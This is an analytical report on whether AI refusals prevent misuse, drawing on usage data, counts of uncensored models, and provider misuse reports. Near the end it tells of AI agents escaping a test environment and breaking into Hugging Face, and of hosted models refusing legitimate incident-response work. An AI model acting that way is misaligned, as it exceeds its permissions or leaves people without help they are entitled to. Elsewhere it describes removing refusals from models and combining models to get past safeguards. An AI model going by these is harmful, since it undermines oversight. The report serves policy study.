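The researchers relied on OpenRouter's labels to identify the subjects of conversations, which they never saw. OpenRouter runs a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from customers who agree to this in return for a discount. The classifier uses a Google service to read up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and assign it to subjects such as programming or role-playing games. The researchers grouped those subjects into broader categories. Consistent labels begin only in May 2025, so the findings about subjects cover about half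 a year.

Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Roughly 52% of that open-weight traffic was roleplay, meaning interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters. Programming came next, at 15–20%. The share of roleplay tokens handled by closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, fell from about 70% in May 2025 to about 42% late in the year.

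Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract roleplay partly because content filters constrain them less. This is plausible, since a refusal can ruin a sexual or violent story halfway through. If they are right, these figures would be the best large-scale evidence that people switch models because of refusals.

Strict models would accept most roleplay. Across all models, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were labeled as role-playing games and only 15.4% as adult content. If open-weight roleplay has the same mix, adult content makes up about 8% of open-weight traffic. That estimate could be too low, because a classifier that reads only the opening of a prompt will miss a fantasy adventure that turns sexual later. It could also overstate how much closed models would refuse, since some of them allow part of this material.

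### Refusals or price

Open-weight models are also cheap, which may matter more to someone playing a game than to a company writing software. On OpenRouter, a million tokens cost about $0.39 with DeepSeek V3 and $1.94 with Claude Sonnet 4. Roleplay uses a lot of tokens because the conversations are long and chat software typically resends the earlier messages with each new one. Aubakirova and colleagues class roleplay as a high-volume use with a low cost per token.

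Price could strongly affect which models people choose when they play for fun and pay their own bills. The researchers describe hobbyists as very sensitive to cost, although they found that, across all the models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. That overall figure compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it could mask a stronger relationship among hobbyists.

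Grok's traffic on OpenRouter is a partial test of whether permissiveness alone attracts roleplay. Grok was very permissive in the Oversight Board's political tests, yet programming dominated xAI's traffic for most of the period, often with more than 80% of tokens. Roleplay rose noticeably only in late November 2025, around the time xAI made a model free through some consumer apps. This suggests that price mattered more than permissiveness, though the free offer also brought in a new audience, and a model that is permissive about politics may not be permissive about sex.

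Price can't fully explain which models people choose either. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are both cheap, open-weight and Chinese, but roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's traffic, while programming made up 40–60% of Qwen's. Strictness doesn't obviously explain the difference, since a version of Qwen was the most permissive model in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Roleplayers may prefer DeepSeek's writing style.

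On this evidence, people probably choose open-weight models for roleplay mostly because of price and writing style. Refusals probably explain a smaller part of this use, concentrated in sexual content. A better test would be to track roleplay traffic after a provider tightened its rules without changing its price. If refusals drive people away, the provider's share should fall within days, with the largest drop in the adult category.

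OpenRouter's traffic also excludes conversations in AI companies' own apps, where most of the public uses AI, and most of what large organisations buy directly. Most importantly for this report, it excludes models that people run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, so small models' falling share on OpenRouter may not mean that fewer people use them.

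These omissions are probably related to refusals. Someone who wants a model that never refuses, and wants nobody to keep records, has good reason to run it at home. Someone with a harmful request has good reason to turn down a discount that involves having their prompts classified. Because the study counts tokens rather than people, a few heavy roleplayers, or one popular app built on OpenRouter, can outweigh thousands of occasional users.

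### What refused users do next

No published study appears to have asked refused users what they did next, or tracked them to find out. There are recorded cases of people changing models after a refusal, but people who gave up leave no such record, so these cases can't show what share of refused users switch.

Research on what follows a refusal tends to look only at a single conversation. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether a model becomes more helpful once a user with a legitimate purpose makes that purpose clearer. A language model plays the user, following instructions such as moving to a related topic. The test is relevant to *b′* in the formula, which is how often honest people could get an answer from the same provider, but not to switching, because the simulated user can't leave the conversation.

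Existing surveys come close to asking how users respond to refusals. Ipsos asked how often people met four kinds of usage limit, but refusals weren't one of them. Awan and colleagues asked paying subscribers what they would do if the price rose by 25%, but not what they would do if a model refused a request. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users, 20% said they would switch to a competitor after the price rise and 14% said they would stop using AI tools altogether.

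A pollster could combine the two by first asking people how often in the past month an AI service had declined a request because of its rules. Those who had been refused would then be asked whether, the last time it happened, they gave up, reworded the request, tried another chatbot, used a model on their own computer, searched the web or asked a person. Finally, the pollster would ask whether they got what they needed, which would give a rough idea of *q′*, the usefulness of the substitute.

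It is hard to find enough people whose requests have been refused. The March survey included 1,032 AI users. If a fifth of them had met a refusal in the past month, about 200 people would answer the follow-up, enough to estimate the switching rate to within about seven percentage points. If only one in fifty had, about 20 would answer, too few to be useful. Pooling several months of responses would help, and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a new monthly tracker that would suit this. Its first wave surveyed 2,015 US adults in October 2026.

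Such a survey would mostly measure *s′*, the switching rate of legitimate users. Few people will tell a pollster that they asked for help with a crime, and the handful who cause most of the harm are unlikely to be in the sample.

Logs could give a more direct estimate of *s*. OpenRouter records when each request was made and which model received it, and Aubakirova and colleagues could already track whether customers returned to a model in later months. With customers' consent, the company could use software to flag refusals and check whether the same account sent a similar request to another model within, for example, an hour. The software would have to match the content of the requests, because people also change models when they move to a new task. Sorting the refusals by subject would give separate rates for topics such as hacking and sexual fiction.

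Even that rate would be hard to apply elsewhere. It would be too low because it would exclude everyone who left OpenRouter for a local model. But OpenRouter's customers can change models without opening a new account, so they probably switch more readily than people who have only used ChatGPT. A company like Comscore can follow people from one provider's site to another's, but the chatbot providers would have to tell it which visits ended in a refusal.

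## The supply of models with their refusals removed

People can remove the refusals from almost any model whose weights they can download, so a user who has been refused can choose from thousands of models that will not refuse. The most detailed count so far, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies.

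### Originals and copies

10a Labs, a security research company, searched the largest model-sharing site for 55 keywords, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. It found 17,727 repositories, the pages where people post a model's files. OpenAI's GPT-5 then discarded about 30% as false matches and sorted the rest into original models, compressed copies, merged models and harmful training data. Nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The totals also leave out private repositories and models shared only on other sites.

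An original, in this count, is a model whose safety training someone has deliberately undone. A compressed copy stores the same model's parameters less precisely. It may lose some accuracy, but it needs much less memory and can run on a cheaper computer. Many of the models are small to begin with. Of all the entries, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits a laptop or a home graphics card. (Models of this size are far less capable than the best hosted ones.)

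People published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts that had made at least one original rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

People who remove refusals from models work with whatever good open-weight models are available. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese ones. If one developer found a way to make its models' refusals permanent, the people who remove them would probably use another developer's models.

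### Why removal at the source does little

Only 24% of the people who make originals also redistribute models. Copying is much more concentrated than making originals, with three accounts producing 52% of the compressed copies. The largest account made 36% of all compressed copies and takes requests from users. When the site removes an original, the copies in other people's accounts stay up.

Each original has 2.4 copies on average. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. Taking down an obscure model may therefore make it hard to find, but the popular ones, which a refused user is most likely to look for, are the hardest to get rid of.

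Copies also spread to other sites. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched five other model-sharing sites for 11,598 such models and found a third of them on at least one. Bans can cause this spread. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that one site had banned more than 5,000 image models designed to imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors, and that users had re-uploaded them to a different site. Those models make pictures, but text models could be re-uploaded in the same way.

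In a smaller example from 10a Labs' own data, one of the three big copying accounts disappeared from the site after the count, along with the 936 copies it had made. The company says these models still exist as copies elsewhere, which is likely, but it doesn't say how many it could still find.

The site's rules ban models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. They don't prohibit uncensored models as such, and a model that has only lost its refusals may not fall under the ban. Stokel-Walker (2026), writing in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the site enforced this rule in October 2026 by removing an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The maker of the altered version had advertised it for cyberattacks. Another altered GLM-5.3 by the same maker, which was not advertised that way, stayed up. The company that runs the site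 did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

Removal could do more if it targeted the accounts that publish compressed copies. Closing the three largest would take down about half of those copies, and 10a Labs calls this the narrowest point in the supply. People would still have the copies they had already downloaded, and someone else could take over the copying, since much of it is automated.

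Even incomplete enforcement may put off some casual users, who in Commey's model mostly take what is easy to get. Alan Woodward, a security researcher, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. People who make the removal tools point out that a model without refusals won't necessarily be used to do harm. One developer told Stokel-Walker that the tool just turns a model into "an answering machine".

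### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched a large code-sharing site and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. Sexual roleplay and stories account for about 6%. Nine applications, less than 1%, exist only to generate malware.

The number of new applications began rising sharply in mid-2025, before the supply of models surged in November, which suggests that the supply of models did not drive the rise. Developers were creating about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise coincided with the growth of a service that installs a model with a single command. In their instructions, 43% of the applications mention that service, while 14% mention downloading from the main model-sharing site. One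 family of models, which the service offers by default, powers 30% of the applications.

This makes sense, because someone who can already choose from thousands of uncensored models gains much more from an easy way to run one than from another thousand models. The timing is weaker evidence than the instructions, because applications built on ordinary models were probably multiplying in 2025 too, and 10a Labs doesn't compare the two kinds of application.

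The study classes 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous. It has no category for harmless ones, so a program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous if it runs on an uncensored model. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include sexual fiction. Only 266 of the applications are cybersecurity tools or malware generators, so at least 145 of the 411 malicious ones must be something else.

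Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications. Two security professionals read the code and instructions of 229 applications and judged most of them benign. They classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for sexual roleplay or stories. Part of the gap may come from the search terms, because Lin and colleagues searched for model names, while 10a Labs also searched for kinds of application, which would find more programs advertised as hacking tools.

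Neither share measures use. A published application may have no users, and the 1,643 averaged about seven "stars", the site's equivalent of likes. A program with an alarming name may be a joke or a tool for testing one's own network, and an ordinary chatbot can help someone write scam emails every day. The 25% therefore describes what developers say their programs are for, as interpreted by GPT-5, and doesn't measure the share of requests that are harmful.

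### Why the totals differ

An earlier count came from Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, who found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The published totals look inconsistent until one sees what each includes:

| Source | Date of count | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Altered models, copies, and models that never had refusals |
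| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching certain keywords, copies included |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies, 547 merged models, 178 datasets |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | over 6,500 | Models with tags such as "uncensored" |

Copies explain much of the difference. They make up 74.5% of the models Lin and colleagues found, and without them the total falls to 2,951, close to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. The search methods also contribute to the difference. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay" and "unlock", which also match models that nobody has uncensored, and a tag search misses models whose makers didn't tag them. Lin and colleagues instead trained a program to classify each model by its description and the models and data it came from. The program could identify an uncensored model even if its name didn't suggest it was one, but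 it also picked up general-purpose models whose developers had never trained them to refuse.

Those models inflate the download count. The average that Lin and colleagues report implies about 179 million downloads in total, four times the 43 million that Sokhansanj counted. One general-purpose model without safety training accounts for 20 million of the 179 million, and many people who downloaded it probably wanted a starting point for their own projects.

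As with gpt-oss-120b, the number of downloads isn't the number of users. Repeat downloads inflate the count, and the site doesn't publish figures per person. Downloads can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. For scale, Sokhansanj notes that one ordinary Qwen model had 38 million downloads, nearly as many as all the uncensored models in the study together.

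It is also unclear how much people use the compressed copies. According to Sokhansanj, they made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. But in the same study, a single account had 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest maker of compressed copies, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.1%. That figure is probably too low, because Sokhansanj identified compressed copies by their labels, which are often missing.

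A model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for five unaltered ones. The altered models that Lin and colleagues tested answered 69%. Orr (2026) reports 96–100% in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* for six models that the security company Alice altered itself. Alice sells protection against harmful AI, but its result suggests that newer methods leave fewer refusals behind. A user refused by a provider might have to try two or three of the older altered models to get an answer.

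### Services that sell uncensored access

Users don't have to run an uncensored model themselves, because some websites do it for them. Lin and colleagues found 52 such websites. Of these, 37 offered sexual roleplay, 15 offered uncensored chat, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code; some offered more than one. Sexual content is far more prominent on these websites than among the published applications, perhaps because people will pay for it. Sokhansanj later thought hosted uncensored models were rare, having found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025, but OpenRouter mostly serves developers.

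About 71% of the sites also offered ordinary models, so a customer could switch from a strict model to a permissive one in the same menu. One roleplay site had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues could confirm only 183 paying accounts from the site's discussion forum, and they treat that number as a minimum.

Newer services aim at businesses. Around the beginning of September 2026, a start-up began selling access to an altered GLM-5.3, with plans from $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). On its website, the company names security testers, content moderation teams and defence contractors as customers. Its search engine keywords include "claude refused prompt alternative", so it evidently expects refused users to look for a substitute. Wright (2026) pointed out in Gizmodo that the company launched a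 cheaper version in October, in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in the software behind most websites.

The start-up's models still refuse to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to SUN MEDIA (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet. Customers can set further rules and keep logs, but the company retains no records by default. In the formula with monitoring, the value of a refusal depends on whether anyone monitors users on the model they switch to. Here the customer does the monitoring, which is useful to an employer but not against a customer who means harm.

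SUN MEDIA also quotes a critic at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who objects that a US company can sell dangerous capabilities without regulation. No federal rule requires developers to include specific safeguards. Hosted services are still easier to stop than downloaded models, because they need servers, payment processors and usually a licence. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 websites used models whose licences restrict commercial use.

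### What each route requires

The routes differ more in the hardware they need than in price:

| Route | Hardware | Skill | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored chat website | Any device with a browser | None | Free trial, then often about $20 a month |
| Uncensored model through an API | Any computer | Some programming | From $0.20 per million input tokens |
| Small uncensored model at home | Graphics card with 16 GB of memory, or less for a compressed copy | Installing software | Free, apart from the computer |
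| Large uncensored model, self-run | Usually rented data-centre machines | Running a server | Rent for as long as it runs |

The first route takes minutes. The website *Uncensored AI Chat* advertises 128 models, 15 of them uncensored, which visitors can try without an account. The API price in the table, from a marketplace that 10a Labs describes, is low even for an ordinary model.

Running a small model at home takes more effort, but most of the hardware is already common. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters. A model of that size needs about 16 GB of memory at full quality and fits on a mid-range gaming card. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts that to about 4 GB. Lin and colleagues found experienced users on three underground forums explaining to newcomers how to set up such models.

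Removing refusals costs the most for large models, which are also the most likely to be good substitutes for a model that refuses. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Once one person has paid this and published the result, anyone can download it. A start-up was selling its own altered version within about a month of GLM-5.3's release, to customers who needed neither the hardware nor the skill to run it. Some users may not need to remove the refusals at all. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Zhipu, used simple techniques to get past the unaltered model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests.

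## People seeking to misuse AI: changing models and combining them

The most direct evidence that some people with harmful aims turn to uncensored models comes from Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco. In August 2026 it published an analysis of AI prompt logs that hackers and suspected criminals had left exposed. One of them, a Spanish-speaking attacker, asked a model to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, probably to steal cryptocurrency. The model refused. After trying for a long time to persuade it, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The attacks succeeded against real apps, and in at least one case the attacker's AI agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

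The refusal delayed this attacker somewhat and apparently prevented little else. The case shows that an uncensored model was good enough for this crime, but it can't be used to estimate *q*, the relative usefulness of the substitute, because nobody can say how much more damage the first model would have made possible.

### Why most people in the logs did not switch

Talos sorts its findings under ten headings, and only this one includes a switch from a model that refused a request to one that didn't. Two others give no evidence either way, because one has no conversations and the other's conversations don't connect AI to the crime. Under the remaining seven, people got at least part of what they wanted with no recorded switch between models.

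Some people seeking to misuse AI met objections that were brief or came late. One was sending test messages to huge lists of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but withdrew the objection after a single claim that it had no way to check. Another person was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The model began refusing requests only after it had delivered a working version, so its refusals could prevent only further improvements. In a third case, involving a toolkit that breaks into organisations without human supervision, Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected.

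In the formula, most of this harm belongs to *b*, the share that the same provider ends up answering. Few people switched models, partly because it was so easy to persuade the first one. If providers made their models harder to persuade, some of these people would presumably switch, as the Spanish-speaking attacker did. The logs are therefore a poor guide to how many people would leave if they couldn't persuade the model to answer.

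Talos chose its cases to show the range of what it found, so one case in ten is not an estimate of how often people switch models. Some of the people in those cases also appear to be legitimate security researchers, and the logs come from people careless enough to leave them where others could find them. Someone who expected a refusal and began with an uncensored model wouldn't count as a switcher. Still, logs from a person's own machine have a major advantage over a provider's records because they can show the person moving from one model to the next.

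### Switches that providers have noticed

A few of the misuse cases that AI companies report involve a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers investigations between December 2025 and August 2026. Its clearest example of switching involves an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic then discovered that the platform's developer had built a fallback that automatically switched to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

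Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days and later extended the fallback to send biology requests to several more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic does not say that the scientists meant harm, and the same research could help with vaccines.

A fallback like this changes what the switching rate measures. For the requests it covers, *s* is close to 1 even if none of the scientists would have looked for another model, because the developer decides once for every customer.

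In a second biology case, the substitute came from Anthropic itself. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all of them with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest models. Filters on the stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. If so, the filters achieved a good deal without making the researcher stop. (The formula counts everything the same provider answers as full-strength help, so this researcher fits better among the switchers, with a low *q*.)

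The third case concerns Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect answers to hacking problems from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to train its own models on them. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This is Anthropic's account of a competitor. If it is right, the effects extend beyond Zhipu, because Zhipu publishes its models' weights, and better hacking skills in GLM would give other users whom Fable refuses a better substitute.

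OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes what one user did after ChatGPT refused a request. In mid-October 2025 the user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. At the end of the month the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign.

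So the user hadn't given up, but OpenAI doesn't know what replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports mentioned local copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, as well as 300 people working on such operations in one province, any of whom could have written the plan. The campaign did very badly. Its YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and platforms reportedly removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. ChatGPT's advice might have helped a little, but in the operations that OpenAI studied, the popularity of the accounts that posted mattered more than whether AI had written the posts. The harm at stake in this refusal, *h*, was probably small.

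People with harmful aims don't always choose the most permissive model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT although they could have run Chinese models at home. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a dissident for one of the groups, but wrote much of the other material they wanted. OpenAI says it can't determine why they preferred an American model. They may have wanted more natural English and accepted the refusals to get it.

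Some people don't know which model they have switched to, so a count based on brand names would get their switches wrong. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of silently forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presenting the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with some of its customers. A user who left Claude for Kimi after a refusal could have ended up back at Claude. One criminal group did the reverse, selling cheap access to "Claude" that really came from a different model. Google reports that Xanthorox, sold on criminal marketplaces as an independent model, actually relies on jailbroken commercial models.

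### What a provider cannot see

After a refusal, a provider's investigators can build a case from the user's reworded prompts, arguments and later requests, but they have no record of what the user does after leaving. Published cases therefore include many users who argued and few who left, and can't be used to estimate how common each response is.

In a hypothetical example, a provider finds that 30% of refused harmful requests get an answer after rewording, and that the users behind the other 70% stop asking its model. If all of those users gave up, the refusals prevented 70% of the harm. If they all switched to a model with a relative usefulness of 0.95, the refusals prevented 3.5%. The provider's logs would be the same in either case.

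Apart from one case of copying answers for training, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or the still more capable Mythos models, which have the company's strongest protections. Those protections may have led would-be attackers to give up on these models, but the attackers may then have used weaker versions of Claude, as the bird flu researcher did, or gone to another company. Anthropic would see misuse of its weaker models but not of another company's.

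Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. An ordinary scammer asking another chatbot to write an email that the first one refused to write is not a notable or novel case, so this kind of switch could be common and still never appear in a report.

Other sources of evidence have different gaps. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on activity seen in Gemini and partly on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Investigators who start from a victim can find attackers who have never used Google's models, but the traces of a break-in may not show which model the attacker used or which one refused first.

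Providers can fill some of the gaps in what they know by sharing information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a report from Anthropic let OpenAI link an influence operation on Claude to people it had already banned from ChatGPT in 2024. It is unclear whether the ban drove them to Claude, since they may have been using both all along. In a later case, OpenAI's tip about a banned user who had returned led Anthropic to an operation producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Matches like these prove that some people use several providers, but they can't be used to calculate how common this is, because nobody can match the people who moved to a local model.

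### When models complement each other

So far the second model has been a substitute for the first. Models can also be complements, each more useful when the person has the other as well. The difference matters for refusals because a person who combines models keeps using the strict provider for whatever it will still do.

In its 2025 report, OpenAI named the use of several models as a growing trend. Most of the known combinations have nothing to do with refusals. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. Anthropic reported that a Chinese studio ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps, on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies to the studio's hired workers, and a third model made the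 profile pictures. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, so the studio had no refusals to work around. It appears to have picked each model for what it did well or cheaply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* mentions a Chinese-linked group that compiled information about individuals with Gemini "and other AI tools", with no sign that a refusal was the reason.

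Combining models can also put part of a project out of a provider's reach. A consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to design and write a surveillance system for about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on a local model at the customer's site. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further engineering work with Claude, but the system kept running.

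In June 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested whether someone could get round refusals by combining a strict model with a permissive one, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. One task was to produce working software with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 trials per combination. The capable models were three versions of Claude 3, which nearly always refused the task. The weaker models were five open-weight models, most of which nearly always complied but often couldn't write good enough code. In the combined trials, the capable model handled only material that looked innocent, and the weaker model handled the openly harmful part.

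The results with Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the three, were:

| Weaker model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |

Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded and Llama 2 70B succeeded in at most 3.3% of trials, but together they succeeded in 42.7%. To test whether dividing the work was enough by itself, the researchers also had a single model do both parts. This raised Llama's success rate only from 2.0%, when it did everything in one go, to 3.3%. The gain came from combining Claude, which had failed because it refused, with Llama, which had failed because it lacked the skill.

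The 43% figure is the most striking, and the other results are more mixed. Mistral and Mixtral already succeeded about a quarter of the time without help, and Mixtral gained only six percentage points from the combination, which could be partly chance. The researchers conclude that the danger grows as either model improves, but the evidence is much better for improvements in the weaker model than in the capable one. With Llama 2 70B, the smallest version of Claude 3 reached 39.0%, almost as high as the largest.

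Jones and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. Claude wrote the programming problems, so they may not resemble what a real attacker needs. And GPT-4, not a security expert, judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. They argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain. That seems right for that pair of models, but less so for the smaller gains. They also report much higher success from combining models in tests with explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

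All of these models are now badly out of date. The problems were at the level of an advanced programming class, and a good open-weight model of 2026 could probably solve many of them alone. For tasks that easy, an attacker no longer needs the strict model. Combining models should matter most for harder tasks, where permissive models still fall short. We can't tell from the experiment how large the effect would be for those tasks, or how much of it would remain if a provider monitored accounts over time.

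### What a refused request leaves out

Combining models makes a provider's refusal less effective. A user who is refused can turn to a more permissive model for that request and still use the strict provider's model for everything the provider still allows.

The experiment's figures give a rough idea of the difference if we suppose that Claude 3 Opus would have succeeded in 80% of trials had it never refused, a number invented for this example. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 3.3%, so its relative usefulness is 0.04. If every refused user switched to it, the refusals would still prevent 96% of the harm. But if those users could also put innocent-looking requests to Opus, they would succeed in 42.7% of trials. The relative usefulness would rise to 0.53, and the refusals would prevent only 47% of the harm. Opus refuses openly harmful requests equally often in both cases, so its refusal rate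 would not reveal the change.

A second model isn't always necessary, because a person can do the openly harmful part. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose requests ChatGPT refused whenever their malicious purpose was plain. The developer instead obtained pieces of code with ordinary uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave the developer any ability that public sources couldn't have provided. If that is correct, the code added little harm, though it may have saved the developer time. But OpenAI has an interest in reaching this conclusion about its own product.

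Anthropic's cases show the same pattern. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer's requests looked like routine web development. Two Iranian surveillance units could not get Claude to write propaganda or explicit profiles of people, but it helped them with much of their software. A Russian buyer of restricted goods asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic describes each of these requests as mundane on its own.

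Refusing all such requests would be unreasonable, because almost everyone who asks for a price quote or help with a web page has an ordinary reason. In the formula, *n*, the number of wrongful refusals for each harmful request blocked, would become very large. So the value of refusing the openly harmful part depends on whether the provider can recognise the rest of the project in some other way.

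### Looking for patterns across requests

OpenAI reports that a meaningful share of harmful activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or harmful depending on the context. To avoid disrupting ordinary users, it says it looks for patterns in what people do over time rather than judging each exchange in isolation.

The cases in Anthropic's report suggest that linking related sessions and accounts can expose misuse, at least eventually. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all of them. Investigators connected the sessions, identified the programme and banned the accounts. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without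 success, and had built simulation tools that it could use without Claude. Anthropic also linked 16 accounts to two Iranian surveillance units, and 29 to one man in Bangladesh who was mass-producing fake news.

Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't prevent misuse in biology, because the same technical question may come from someone developing a painkiller or someone developing a poison. The company wants to combine filters with checks on who users are and where they work, and to keep enough records to spot misuse later. But some customers and intermediaries have agreements under which providers keep no records of their conversations, and the unauthorised biology platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking.

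Resellers cause a related problem by sending many customers' messages through one account. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A pattern in that account's traffic might come from one person carrying out a plan or from the unrelated requests of several people.

The most serious limit is that each provider sees only its own part of a project. If the openly harmful part happens on another model, the rest may look entirely innocent however long the provider watches. Sharing information helps when the other model is hosted, but not when it runs locally, because there is no second company to tell. Anthropic, for instance, told other AI companies about the dating apps so that they could act against the studio's use of their models.

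However, people who combine models have to keep returning to the provider's model, which gives the provider more chances to notice them. OpenAI learned of the campaign against Takaichi because the user returned to ChatGPT for help with a status report after it had refused an earlier request. If the user had taken the status report to a local model too, OpenAI would have had a record of one refusal but wouldn't have known that the campaign went ahead.

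## Legitimate users who are refused and go elsewhere

Safety policies also turn away people with good reasons for asking. In one well-documented case, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind the largest site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Its staff asked leading hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on the company's own machines.

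### The Hugging Face break-in

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents had broken in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that they were its own. It had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The models escaped from the closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to get them.

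The intruders had left more than 17,000 recorded events in the logs, so the staff used language-model agents to go through them, starting with hosted models. But the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face did not name the models at first. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the company later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work". The models evidently did some of it. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article by the Italian IT firm noze, adds that the safeguards treated taking apart an attack program the same as launching one.

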